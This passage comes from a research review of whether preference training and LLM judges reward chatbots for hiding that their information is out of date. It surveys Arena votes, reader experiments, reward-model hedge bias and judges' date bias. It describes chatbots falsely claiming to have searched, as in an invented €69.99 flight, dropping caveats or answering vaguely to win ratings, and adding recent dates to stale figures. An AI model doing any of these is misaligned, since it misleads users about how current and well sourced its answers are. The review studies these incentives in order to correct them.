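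They have a similar worry about HH-RLHF, that a model might learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty instead of learning to be helpful. A reward model trained on enough varied examples could learn the difference, so the danger is greatest when the data contains few useful disclosures.

In one of their experiments, the researchers trained a reward model on Arena votes and tested whether it preferred safe answers. It chose correctly 8.9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, which fits the voters' strong dislike of refusals. The researchers then reversed the choice in up to 1,000 pairs where a refusal had most clearly lost to an unsafe answer. Accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other tests. Developers could try the same correction on pairs where an answer that usefully warned it might be out of date lost to an outdated answer with no warning. To find those pairs,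 they would need to know what was true on the day of each vote.

### Signs that a model has looked something up

Web search changes the comparison because an answer can now show evidence that it is current. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) opened a section of Arena for models with web search, which ran from 18 March to 8 May 2025. They collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models. To test whether the votes were more than noise, they had three experts judge 100 of the pairs of answers. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices.

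Users favored answers with more citations. In a Bradley–Terry model with added features, the coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so an increase of one unit on the study's normalized scale raised an answer's odds of winning by about 23%. The coefficient for length was larger, at 0.334, but it was less than half that for simple factual questions.

To check whether the citations supported the text, the researchers then had a language model split the answers from about 800 conversations into separate claims and compare each claim with the page cited for it. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Users apparently gave answers credit for citing a source without checking what it contained.

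This supports part of the hypothesis. A citation is a visible sign that the model has looked something up, and people seem to reward that sign even when the source is irrelevant. But the study doesn't show that they would reward a false claim to have searched, because these models did search the web. An answer with several irrelevant links may also have been better in other ways, and Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational.

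Users also seemed to care whether information was actually recent. Answers that cited Wikipedia won slightly less often, with a coefficient of −0.071. The researchers read some of the rejected answers and found that Wikipedia articles were often too long and general, or unsuitable for a question about current events. In one example about sports news, the user preferred an answer that cited a news outlet with more recent information over one based on Wikipedia. People who favor answers that look up to date may therefore also favor answers that are up to date, at least when they can see the difference by comparing the two.

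A further test, in the ordinary part of Arena, compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with search and one without. The site hid citations so that they wouldn't sway voters. Over 544 comparisons the two were about equal, with 143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the version without it and 245 ties. On factual questions, though, users preferred the version with search, which Miroyan and colleagues attribute to its more precise figures, names and dates. Evidently a date in an answer doesn't always put readers off, although they may react differently to a date that warns of old information than to one that adds precision.

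When Miroyan and colleagues entered the version without search in the search section, it won 90 comparisons against the models that could search, lost 126 and tied 99. Its disadvantage was again clearest on factual questions. They didn't report how often it admitted that it lacked current data, so we can't tell from these votes whether users disliked old information or disliked being told that it was old.

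## Experiments on how readers respond to caveats, recent dates and human-like wording

Arena votes can't show whether people rejected a caveat or the weaker answer that came with it. An experiment can separate the two, because researchers change one feature of a text and randomly assign readers to each version. The experiments below varied expressions of doubt, disclaimers, refusals, the age of news items and human-like wording. None tested a statement that a chatbot's information might be out of date, so they bear on the hypothesis only by analogy.

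They also measured whether people liked an answer, which is what preference training picks up, and whether they relied on it, for instance by repeating it as their own. A caveat on an old gold price works if it makes readers rely on the figure less. Training on raters' choices would remove the caveat only if it also made raters like the answer less.

### Doubt about a particular answer

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine, using any resources they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot, and they were right for half of the questions. One of the three groups saw answers that expressed no doubt. For the other two, half of the answers opened with doubt instead of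 "Yes" or "No", in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The rest of each answer stayed the same.

| Measure | No AI | Plain answers | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Gave the correct answer | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
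| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | n/a | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | n/a | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | n/a | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Compared with plain answers, first-person doubt made a statistically significant difference to every measure in the table except the belief that the system was trustworthy, while impersonal doubt made no significant difference to any of them.

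The wish to use the system is the measure closest to a rater's choice between answers. It fell by 0.34 points with first-person doubt, and the standard errors imply that individual ratings varied by about 1 point. On a rough calculation, a random person from the plain group would therefore give a higher rating than a random person from the first-person group about 60% of the time. That is a Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.4, similar to the gaps in the Arena votes.

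Impersonal doubt scored slightly higher than plain answers, although the margin of error allows for a penalty of up to about 0.2 points. If the result carries over to old data, the wording of a disclosure could matter a lot. "In June 2025 gold was at about $3,300" is impersonal, while the stock phrase "I don't have access to real-time data" is in the first person. But "I'm not sure" expresses doubt about whether the answer is right at all, not just whether it is current. The participants also rated the whole system after eight questions rather than choosing between two answers.

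Kim and colleagues added expressions of doubt at random to right and wrong answers alike. That made the comparison clean, but it also made half of the warnings needless. One participant complained that the system was "very non-committal". A chatbot that expressed doubt only when it had reason to might lose less goodwill.

Participants who read answers with first-person doubt got 9 percentage points more of the questions right, which Kim and colleagues attribute to their accepting fewer of the system's wrong answers. Their accuracy was about the same whether a given answer expressed doubt (76%) or not (74%), which suggests that occasional doubt made them more careful in general. They still did no better than people who answered without the AI.

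The experiment also recorded how often participants checked the answers. Those in the plain group reported doing their own internet search for about 19% of the questions. Across the three groups that saw AI answers, participants clicked on a cited link for roughly a third of the questions. Both rates are above the 13% threshold calculated earlier for a fact that is almost certainly stale, such as the price of gold, but below the 43% threshold for a fact with a 30% chance of being stale. In the first-person group, participants searched for 34% of the questions when the answer expressed doubt and 23% when it didn't. Readers may therefore check answers that express doubt more closely than confident ones, although the confident ones may need more checking.

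### General disclaimers

A disclaimer can also warn about the system as a whole rather than any one answer. Bo, Kumar and colleagues, in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, tested this kind of disclaimer in 2024 with 199 students in a Canadian university database course. The students answered a hard question alone, then revised their answer with help from a tutor built on GPT-4. For about half of them, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder of its limits and advice to check the reply.

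The tutor often gave poor advice on this question, and students lost an average of 0.10 points out of 1 by revising their answers, even as their confidence rose. Those who saw the disclaimer lost 0.05 points, compared with 0.14 for the others. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Students who saw the disclaimer also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words compared with 22.

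Bo and colleagues found no significant effect of the disclaimer on how helpful or trustworthy students thought the tutor was, or on whether they intended to use it again. The disclaimer may therefore have reduced reliance on the tutor without making students like it noticeably less, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis requires. However, students wanted citations, accuracy figures or a guarantee from the instructor rather than more disclaimers, and some said that checking the tutor's answers shouldn't be their job.

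Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested the effect of adding a disclaimer more relevant to this report, which said that a chatbot's training data were uncertain. They gave 508 people information from the chatbot about nanoparticles in sunscreen. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. People's existing attitudes mattered more.

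*Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments with scientific information written by AI. In all three, the type of disclaimer had no effect on how people perceived the text and only minor effects on how they perceived the author. In the first experiment, describing AI's strengths or its limitations in the disclaimer made no difference to credibility, but evaluative wording in the text made the information less credible than neutral wording did. In the third, a basic disclaimer did no better or worse than none, but disclaimers that detailed either strengths or limitations raised credibility ratings. Admitting limitations therefore helped, if anything, but so did praising the AI, so candor may not have been the reason. Readers might have taken any detailed disclaimer as a sign of care.

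These results count against the idea that readers penalize every caveat, but they don't rule out a small penalty, which may be enough to affect preference training. If Greussing and colleagues split their 508 participants into two equal groups, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. With a difference of that size, the version without the disclaimer would get the higher rating in about 57% of random pairings, close to the 56% that corresponds to Pasch's raw gap of 0.26. The study could therefore have missed a penalty as large as the one in the Arena votes. Judging credibility is also a different task from choosing an answer, and a rater who sees two answers side by side is more likely to notice that one has a disclaimer.

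First-person doubt probably affected readers differently from a general notice because it applied to a specific answer. "I'm not sure, but" replaced a plain yes or no, so nobody could read the answer without it. A general notice is easy to skip, especially for people who have seen it many times. Raters have no reason to penalize a notice they skip, but it also does little for users who need to know that a particular price is old.

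### Refusals and partial answers

Nahar and colleagues' participants, as described earlier, were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a refusal can be made more acceptable. Its 480 participants, all in the United States, each rated eight exchanges with a chatbot. The questions seemed harmless, such as a request for classic jokes, but came with either an innocent motive (compiling a coffee-table book) or a malicious one (offending people). The chatbot responded in one of five ways. The right-hand column gives a rough equivalent of each for someone who asks for today's gold price.

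| Response | What the chatbot did in the study | Equivalent for the gold price |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declined without a reason | "I can't answer that." |
| Refusal with explanation | Declined and gave a reason | "I can't give today's price because I have no live data." |
| Redirection | Declined but offered related information | "I can't give today's price, but I can suggest where to look." |
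| Partial answer | Gave general information without mentioning any limit | "Gold prices depend on interest rates, the dollar and demand." |
| Full answer | Answered completely | Today's price |

People liked full answers best, whatever the motive. Compared with full answers, partial answers lowered ratings such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again less than half as much as direct refusals did. Explanations and redirections fell between partial answers and refusals, with explanations rated slightly higher, particularly on transparency.

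Zheng and colleagues defined partial answers as deliberately vague or incomplete, and told the model that wrote them to leave out any statement about limitations. The popularity of these answers suggests that readers mind a gap less when nobody points it out, which fits the hypothesis better than the hope that readers will prefer candor. It doesn't show that readers will accept an honest answer as long as it gives them something. However, readers responded better to an explanation than to a bare refusal, which is some evidence against the hypothesis because it means that giving the reason for a limit makes the limit less unwelcome.

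These effects would probably differ in size for outdated information. A refusal on safety grounds implies that the chatbot could help but the user isn't trusted, and Arena voters penalized such refusals more than technical ones. The study also didn't test anything like the answer that matters most here, an old figure with its date and a warning. Such an answer is more specific and more candid than the study's partial answers, and the results don't show which difference would matter more to readers.

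The result on expectations may carry over better. How well a response matched people's expectations explained more of the variation in their ratings than any other factor in the study, including the motive they had been assigned. A caveat that a chatbot doesn't know today's prices is therefore likely to annoy someone who expected it to, but may not bother someone who knows it has no web search.

In Bo and colleagues' experiment, an attempt to manage students' expectations of the tutor in advance seems to have raised them instead. Before using it, some of the students read a description of what it would and wouldn't do. Their ratings of how helpful it would be rose by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.03 among students who read an unrelated text. After using the tutor, those who had read the description lowered their ratings by 1.28 points, while the others lowered theirs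 by 0.83.

### Recent dates

*News cues* (Sundar, Knobloch‐Westerwick and Hastall, 2007) examined how people judge short news items like those on Google News, which show the name of the source, the time since the story broke and the number of related articles. In an online experiment with two levels of source credibility, three of recency and six of related coverage, 523 people rated how credible and newsworthy the items were and how likely they were to click on them. The source had the largest effect. When its credibility was low, there was some evidence that the effects of recency and related coverage combined.

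Xu (2013), in *Social Recommendation, Source Credibility, and Recency Effects of News Cues*, ran a similar experiment on a site where users recommend stories to each other. Each story had few or many recommendations, a more or less credible source, and a more or less recent date. The number of recommendations had the largest influence on whether people believed a story and would click on it. A recent date, together with a credible source, instead made a story seem more newsworthy.

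People notice how recent something is, but these experiments give little reason to think that a recent date alone makes them believe it. The effect Xu found was on newsworthiness, which depends partly on how new something is. Judging a gold price may be more like judging newsworthiness than judging an ordinary fact, because an old price is of little use even if it was correct at the time.

These findings are hard to apply to chatbots for two reasons. Arena answers are anonymous, so they lack the cue that dominated in Sundar and colleagues' experiment, and recency might count for more. Also, both experiments compared newer dates with older ones, whereas the hypothesis is about an old date versus no date. Neither experiment tested whether readers treat an undated answer as new or become suspicious because the date is missing.

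### Human-like wording

The largest test of whether people prefer human-like wording found that they prefer less human-like wording, the opposite of what one would expect if they liked chatbots to sound like someone who is present in the world. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) measured how human a text sounds by having GPT-2, an early language model, estimate how likely the text is to follow "He said" or "She said" compared with "It said". "Hello!" scores high and computer code scores low. The paper applied this measure to more than 400,000 examples, including five datasets of preferences.

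In all five, the preferred answers sounded less human on average. The gap was largest in PRISM, at about 4%, and didn't vary significantly with people's age, gender, race or experience with chatbots. For greetings, though, people preferred answers that sounded about 3% more human. The gaps are small, but many other things influence which answer people choose, and the average gap was in the same direction in all five.

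Cheng and colleagues then tested this preference directly by using DPO to train Llama 3 8B on 500 pairs in which people had preferred the less human-like answer. They compared the resulting model with the original on 500 prompts where the two differed noticeably in tone, and 492 participants rated five pairs each. The less human-like model won on 40% of the prompts and the original on 36%, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm that people dislike human-like wording, but it also gives no sign that they want more of it. Some participants preferred the original because it was friendlier. Others objected to an AI feigning feelings, such as by "implying that it's sorry".

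This is the best evidence against the part of the hypothesis about sounding present. On balance, people didn't reward chatbots for sounding like a person, though they had hundreds of thousands of opportunities to do so. In one preference pair, for example, the models were asked how old they were. One said it was 30, the other said it was an AI without a physical form, and the person chose the second answer.

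Part of the apparent dislike of human-like wording could be a dislike of first-person caveats. The word "I" is among the features most strongly associated with a human-like score, and caveats often contain it. In another pair, the rejected and supposedly more human answer included the words "as a responsible and honest assistant, I cannot", while the preferred one went straight to the requested file. Kim and colleagues' experiment gives this reading some support, because "I'm not sure" lowered people's wish to use the system without making it seem more human to them. In addition, the choices in UltraFeedback, one of the five datasets, came from a language model instead of human readers.

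### Claims that a machine could or couldn't truthfully make

A chatbot can also claim to be present, for example by saying it has checked a price, without sounding human, so it matters which claims people find acceptable from a machine. Gros, Li and Yu (2022) studied this in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, using 880 short exchanges from nine sources, mostly datasets that developers use to train chatbots. They asked 286 people to imagine that a machine had given the reply, then rate whether the machine could truthfully say it and whether they were comfortable with it. Some participants imagined a humanoid robot and others a chatbot from 2027, which made little difference.

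The answers depended heavily on the kind of claim. Participants judged about half of the statements in one collection of invented personal profiles to be impossible for a machine, compared with about a fifth of replies from Reddit. A common explanation was that machines can't have feelings or preferences. But participants were uncomfortable with only about 30% of the profile statements, so they must not have minded many of the ones they considered untrue for a machine.

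Readers accepted almost every reply from MultiWOZ, a dataset of conversations about tasks such as restaurant reservations, as something a machine could truthfully say. A claim to have looked up a price is the same kind of statement. Readers can tell from the sentence alone that "That movie made me cry" is false for any chatbot, but they can't judge "I've just checked" that way. The objections Gros and colleagues recorded therefore offer little protection against false presence claims, and the spread of web search has made such claims more believable since 2022.

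In one example from Cheng and colleagues' test, the prompt asked for the cheapest flight from Rome to Vienna in August. The original model wrote that it would use a flight search engine and then listed results. The model trained to sound less human wrote "I've searched for the cheapest flights" and gave exact times and a price of €69.99. Neither model appears to have been able to search. The participant preferred the less human-like answer and commented only that it was less wordy.

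## How reward models and LLM judges score admissions of limits

Reward models and LLM judges stand in for people during training, and they may copy people's preferences, exaggerate them or add new ones. They are easier to study than people in one respect, because researchers can give them the same answer thousands of times with one phrase changed and measure how the phrase affects the score. Most of these tests have used hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", and only a few have involved dates.

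### An early reward model and its training data

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested a reward model released by OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. The model scored replies to questions about countries' capitals, and the replies differed in how they began. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, confident markers such as "I'm sure it's" scored 0.82, and hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" scored −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain statements and hedges means the plain version would win more than 99% of comparisons.

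They then looked for the same pattern in four preference datasets that OpenAssistant had used to train the model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, and confident markers appeared in 2.72% and 2.95%. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones, while plain texts won 9% more often than confident ones. The raters were therefore biased against hedges but not in favor of confident markers.

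A chatbot can sound more current by leaving out the warning that its gold price dates from June 2025, or by adding "I've just checked". A bias against hedges rewards only the omission, whereas a bias towards confident language might also reward the addition. The data from Zhou and colleagues fit the idea that training removes warnings, but they give little reason to expect it to add claims like "I've just checked". This isn't conclusive, because "I've just checked" describes an action rather than a level of confidence, as "I'm sure" does.

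Removing the warning may be enough to mislead people. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on plain statements 86% of the time, confident ones 89% of the time and hedged ones about 10% of the time, so they evidently took the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence.

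The reward model's bias was at least 30 times as large as the raters', measured as a Bradley–Terry gap. The raters' 9% difference corresponds to a gap of 0.09 to 0.18, depending on whether it means a relative difference or percentage points. Some of the disparity probably comes from the test, which scored openings such as "I think it's" instead of complete answers.

### Newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the OpenAssistant model and four newer reward models on complete answers. Three of the newer models came from the Skywork series and one from the Allen Institute for AI. One of the Skywork models was the leader on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The questions covered general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. Each answer had a direct version ("The answer is X") and a hedged one ("I'm not entirely sure, but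 I think the answer is X").

The researchers expect a good reward model to rank answers in this order, from highest score to lowest: direct correct, hedged correct, hedged wrong, direct wrong. All five models departed from this order. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The table also shows how often a wrong answer scored higher with a hedge than without one, as a simple average over the four sets of questions. "Corrected" refers to a repair described below.

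| Reward model | Accuracy lost to a hedge, original (points) | Accuracy lost, corrected | Wrong answers that score higher with a hedge, original | Same, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 34% | 46% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 5% | 60% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 13% | 64% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 26% | 70% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 5% | 60% |

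The comparison between two wrong answers most resembles the gold price case. In December, the June price is wrong as a current price with or without a warning, so what matters is which version scores higher. The Skywork Llama model, the leader on RewardBench 2, favored the hedged version only about 5% of the time. These percentages don't show how much a hedge lowers the score, so they can't be used in the formula for the effect of training.

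The OpenAssistant model penalized hedges much less here than in the test by Zhou and colleagues. On questions that it ranked correctly without hedges, it preferred the direct version of the correct answer 64–79% of the time, compared with more than 99% in the earlier test. Its small loss of accuracy is misleading, because even without hedges it picked the correct answer only about half the time, no better than guessing. The newer models picked the correct answer far more often, but most of them also penalized hedges more consistently. One exception was the Allen Institute model, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time on a set of questions with plausible wrong options.

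The proposed correction doesn't require retraining. A reward model represents each answer internally as a list of numbers, h, before turning it into a score. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for hedged answers and for the same answers without hedges, and took the difference between the averages as the direction, p, in which a hedge moves an answer. They scaled p to length 1 and removed that component from every answer:

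corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The correction nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models mostly favored direct answers on questions they could rank correctly and hedged answers on those they got wrong, where hedging is useful. They also favored uncertainty more than before in RewardBench 2's varied answers, so the effect wasn't limited to quiz questions.

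A related experiment was less successful. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct and incorrect answers, then applied a correction to remove the reward models' preferences among these labels. This raised the correlation between the preferred label and the model's accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B, but reduced it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama 8B. A half-strength correction did no harm to Skywork Llama 8B, so a developer would have to tune the correction for each reward model.

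The correction might also have little effect on the scores of outdated answers. A reward model that learned the name of a company's former CEO would treat that name as a known answer, so it could still favor answers that give the name without a warning. Fein and colleagues didn't test whether chatbots trained with the corrected reward models hedge more often.

### LLM judges compared with users

The evidence on LLM judges covers admissions of missing data as well as hedges. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs of Arena answers that the earlier study of user votes used. The new regression used the same controls except for which model wrote each answer, and that omission probably explains why its figures for users are slightly smaller than the earlier ones.

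The judges declared far fewer ties than users did, so changes in win rates are hard to compare between the two. The table therefore also gives approximate Bradley–Terry gaps, calculated by applying the changes in win and loss rates to a normal answer.

| Who judged | Ties for normal answers | Technical disclaimer: change in win rate (points) | Gap | Technical refusal: change in win rate (points) | Gap |
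|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 31% | −9.0 | 0.5 | −20.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | −5.6 | 0.3 | −19.8 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3% | −12.4 | 0.5 | −29.4 | 1.3 |

Judging by the size of the gap, Llama penalized technical disclaimers about as much as users did, and GPT-4o penalized them roughly half as much. Llama's win rates make it look much harsher than users, mainly because it almost never declared a tie. Replacing human raters with these judges might weaken the incentive to drop disclaimers but wouldn't remove it.

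Refusing on ethical grounds lowered an answer's win rate by 32 points with users, but by only 12 with GPT-4o as the judge and 23 with Llama. Pasch suggests that developers train models to favor caution about harm, and that the models reward it when they act as judges. The judges apparently don't show similar leniency when a chatbot says it lacks real-time data. Pasch used a standard prompt to ask which answer was better, so a judge instructed to reward candor might behave differently.

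People can also ignore hedges when they have a clear task. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), people graded answers against a reference answer, and their accuracy barely changed when the answers contained hedges (87.0%, compared with 87.3%). LLM judges were biased against the hedges. Asking raters whether an answer is correct, instead of which answer they like, may therefore protect hedges better when the raters are people. But it wouldn't necessarily reward a chatbot for warning that its information may be out of date, because a rater who ignores the warning gives no credit for it.

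### How a slight bias in the data can grow

The OpenAssistant model had a stronger bias than its training data, but Zhou and colleagues compared sentence openings with natural texts. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison for five other features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They started with 2,500 examples from the data used to train four reward models and counted how often the chosen answer had a feature that the rejected one lacked. When only one answer used jargon, for example, raters chose it 54.4% of the time.

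To isolate each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to contain more of it, then rewrite those answers to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, they differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the reward models' choices.

The reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. On average, having more of a feature correlated positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36) but negatively with people's (−0.12). Lists caused much less disagreement, about 15%. Raters had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time in the training data, and people in the experiment liked lists too.

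A preference of 54.4% is about as strong as the dislike of technical disclaimers in the raw Arena votes. If reward models treat disclaimers as they treat jargon, their scores could turn raters' weak dislike of disclaimers into a strong one. This is a guess, because the study didn't include disclaimers. Some of the reward models' preferences may also come from earlier training.

The researchers also tried to fix the biases by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. This reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% on average and left performance on an earlier version of RewardBench almost unchanged. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness but rose by about 4 to 5 points for lists and flattery. The reward models hadn't favored those two features more than people did, so the new examples overcorrected them. Adding examples that reward staleness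 disclosures could likewise produce needless caveats if developers don't first measure the bias they want to correct.

Given the vagueness result, a chatbot might also avoid a disclosure by answering vaguely. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalize vague claims less because they are harder to prove false. A vague reply about gold, like the partial answers in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, would contain neither an old price nor a warning. A reward model that scores vague answers highly might rank it above an old price honestly labeled with its date.

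### When the judge sees a date

The date attached to an answer can influence an LLM judge even when the text stays the same. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave LLM judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, with one answer in each pair labeled as dating from 2025 and the other from 1950. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and 42% when the labels were swapped. That corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.6 between the two labels. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 58% and 42%.

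In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six judges and checked their explanations. On factual questions, four never mentioned the dates. Qwen3 235B mentioned them in 57% of its explanations, yet swapping the date labels still changed how often it chose the first answer by 32 percentage points. A developer who read only the explanations could easily miss the effect.

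LLMs that rank search results similarly favor passages with recent dates. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages for each query, then added false publication dates and had them rank the passages again. They dated the lowest-ranked passage 1 January 2025 and each passage above it a year earlier, so the top passage was dated 1926. In the second ranking, the average date of the top ten was 0.8 to 4.8 years later, depending on the model and the collection of passages, and one passage moved 95 places.

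In another test, four open models chose between two passages that people had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other one 2025, which reversed between 9% and 25% of each model's choices. Some reversals may have come from adding any text at all, since the researchers never tested both passages with the same date. Larger models were generally less sensitive to the dates, but all were affected.

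Favoring a newer date makes sense for a question about today's gold price, but these dates were false, and the passages with newer dates contained no newer information. In web search, the bias could lead a chatbot to pages that look recent instead of better ones. In training, if a judge prefers an answer that begins "As of December 2026", a chatbot could raise its score by adding that date to a price from June 2025.

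All of these experiments compared a text with a newer date to one with an older date, so they don't show that an old date scores worse than no date. In preference training, the choice may be between "In June 2025 gold was at about $3,300" and an undated price. A label of 1950 is also much more extreme than a date from last year, and may reasonably make a judge suspect that a scientific explanation is outdated.

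### When the judge's own knowledge is old

An LLM judge may also fail to identify which answer is current. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the hypothetical example of a judge that prefers an answer based on the World Health Organization's 2020 guidelines because it lacks information about the newer ones. The survey suggests letting judges search for information.

Giving an LLM judge the right answer may not be enough to make it grade correctly. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that LLM judges graded less reliably when the researchers replaced the reference answer with one that conflicted with what the judge had learned. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement matched what the judge had learned. The judges could therefore follow the grading procedure, but they tended to rely on their learned knowledge when the reference contradicted it. *Task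 Matters* (2025) describes a similar case in which GPT-4o rejected an answer that matched the supplied text but contradicted what the model had learned.

These researchers altered the texts, so the judges' knowledge was often right and the supplied answer wrong. But a correct answer can also conflict with a judge's knowledge when that knowledge is out of date. A judge whose training data on PayPal ends in 2025 might mark the new CEO's name as an error and reward the former CEO's name. In training, this would penalize a chatbot for using newer information. The judge would also treat a warning that the old name may be outdated as unnecessary. These effects are inferred from the altered texts, not measured on real changes in the world.

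*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested judges on real changes. The researchers took 48 internet standards that newer documents had replaced and wrote answers that cited the old version as current. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but no sentence stating that one replaced the other. In some tests they also saw a line from a record of replacements, from which the researchers had deleted half the links. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations with deleted links each judge caught.

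| Judge | Documents only | With a record saying "in force" | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges could often tell that a document was out of date, but they mostly stopped objecting when the record didn't list its replacement. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't restore their performance. The warning helped three of the four judges, but it also made GPT-5.5 and Gemini wrongly reject more citations of documents that were still valid.

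By the earlier calculation, when a fact has a 30% chance of being stale, disclosure scores higher only if the judge catches more than about 43% of stale answers. All four judges caught more than that with the documents alone, and all four caught less with the incomplete record. A judge that sees only a question and two answers has neither, and may catch even fewer. Shah and colleagues didn't test answers that warned they might be out of date, so their results help estimate the penalty for a stale answer but not the score for a disclosure.

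### From a hedge to a dated disclosure

No known study reports how reward models score an answer that gives the date of its information and warns that it may be out of date. The strongest results above concern phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure", and applying them to warnings about old gold prices is an inference.

A hedge expresses doubt without giving the reason for it. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) review research on how people use hedges and report that "possible" can stand for a probability anywhere from 17% to 89%. People also hedge out of politeness or to avoid blame. The sentence "In June 2025 gold was at about $3,300" states a past price without expressing doubt about it, and the date helps readers judge how far the price might have moved since.

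A reward model that penalizes "I think" might therefore score the dated statement well for being direct and specific. Or it might score the statement poorly for not answering the question about today's price or for containing an old date. The longer version, "June 2025 is the latest month I have information for", has a further risk of a low score, because the LLM judges behind the Tülu 3 data tended to penalize answers that mentioned a chatbot's own abilities or limits.

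## Whether training stages raise or lower disclosure

A bias in reward models matters only if training on their scores changes what a chatbot writes. Researchers can test this by asking a model the same questions before and after each training stage. The most useful comparison so far comes from a benchmark of questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, including some whose answers have changed since its training.

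### What AbstentionBench measures

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets and tests 20 models. It counts any answer that isn't definitive as an abstention, including "I don't know", a request for missing details and a correction of a false assumption. For facts that change over time, a model abstains if it explains that it has no real-time information, or if it gives an approximate answer with a disclaimer about its cutoff. The dated gold price would therefore count as an abstention only if it came with a warning. This makes abstention on such questions much closer to staleness disclosure than the refusals and hedges in most of the studies above.

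The benchmark's "stale" category draws on FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that Vu, Iyyer and colleagues wrote for *FreshLLMs* (2023) and promised to keep updating. Some answers almost never change, some change over several years and some change within a year. A fourth group of questions contains false premises. Vu and colleagues left out anything likely to change more than once a week, such as the price of gold. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the answers in the versions of 28 October and 18 December 2024, and decided that a model should abstain if the answer had changed. The category apparently also includes time-dependent questions from CoCoNot (2024), a dataset of requests that a chatbot shouldn't simply fulfill.

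The FreshQA labels cover too narrow a period for some models, so the benchmark can count useful disclosures as mistakes. For example, Llama 3.1 has a cutoff of December 2023, so it can't know about an answer that changed in March 2024. But if the answer then stayed the same from October to December, the benchmark treats the question as answerable and a disclosure as needless.

A small LLM judge, Llama 3.1 8B, decided which answers were abstentions. It was 88% accurate on a sample that the researchers had labeled by hand. It missed 17% of the abstentions, and 14% of the answers it identified as abstentions weren't. The researchers also told the judge whether the model was supposed to abstain, which may have influenced its decisions, although they warned it that this information could be wrong. The sample came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so the judge's accuracy on other models may differ.

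### The Tülu 3 comparison

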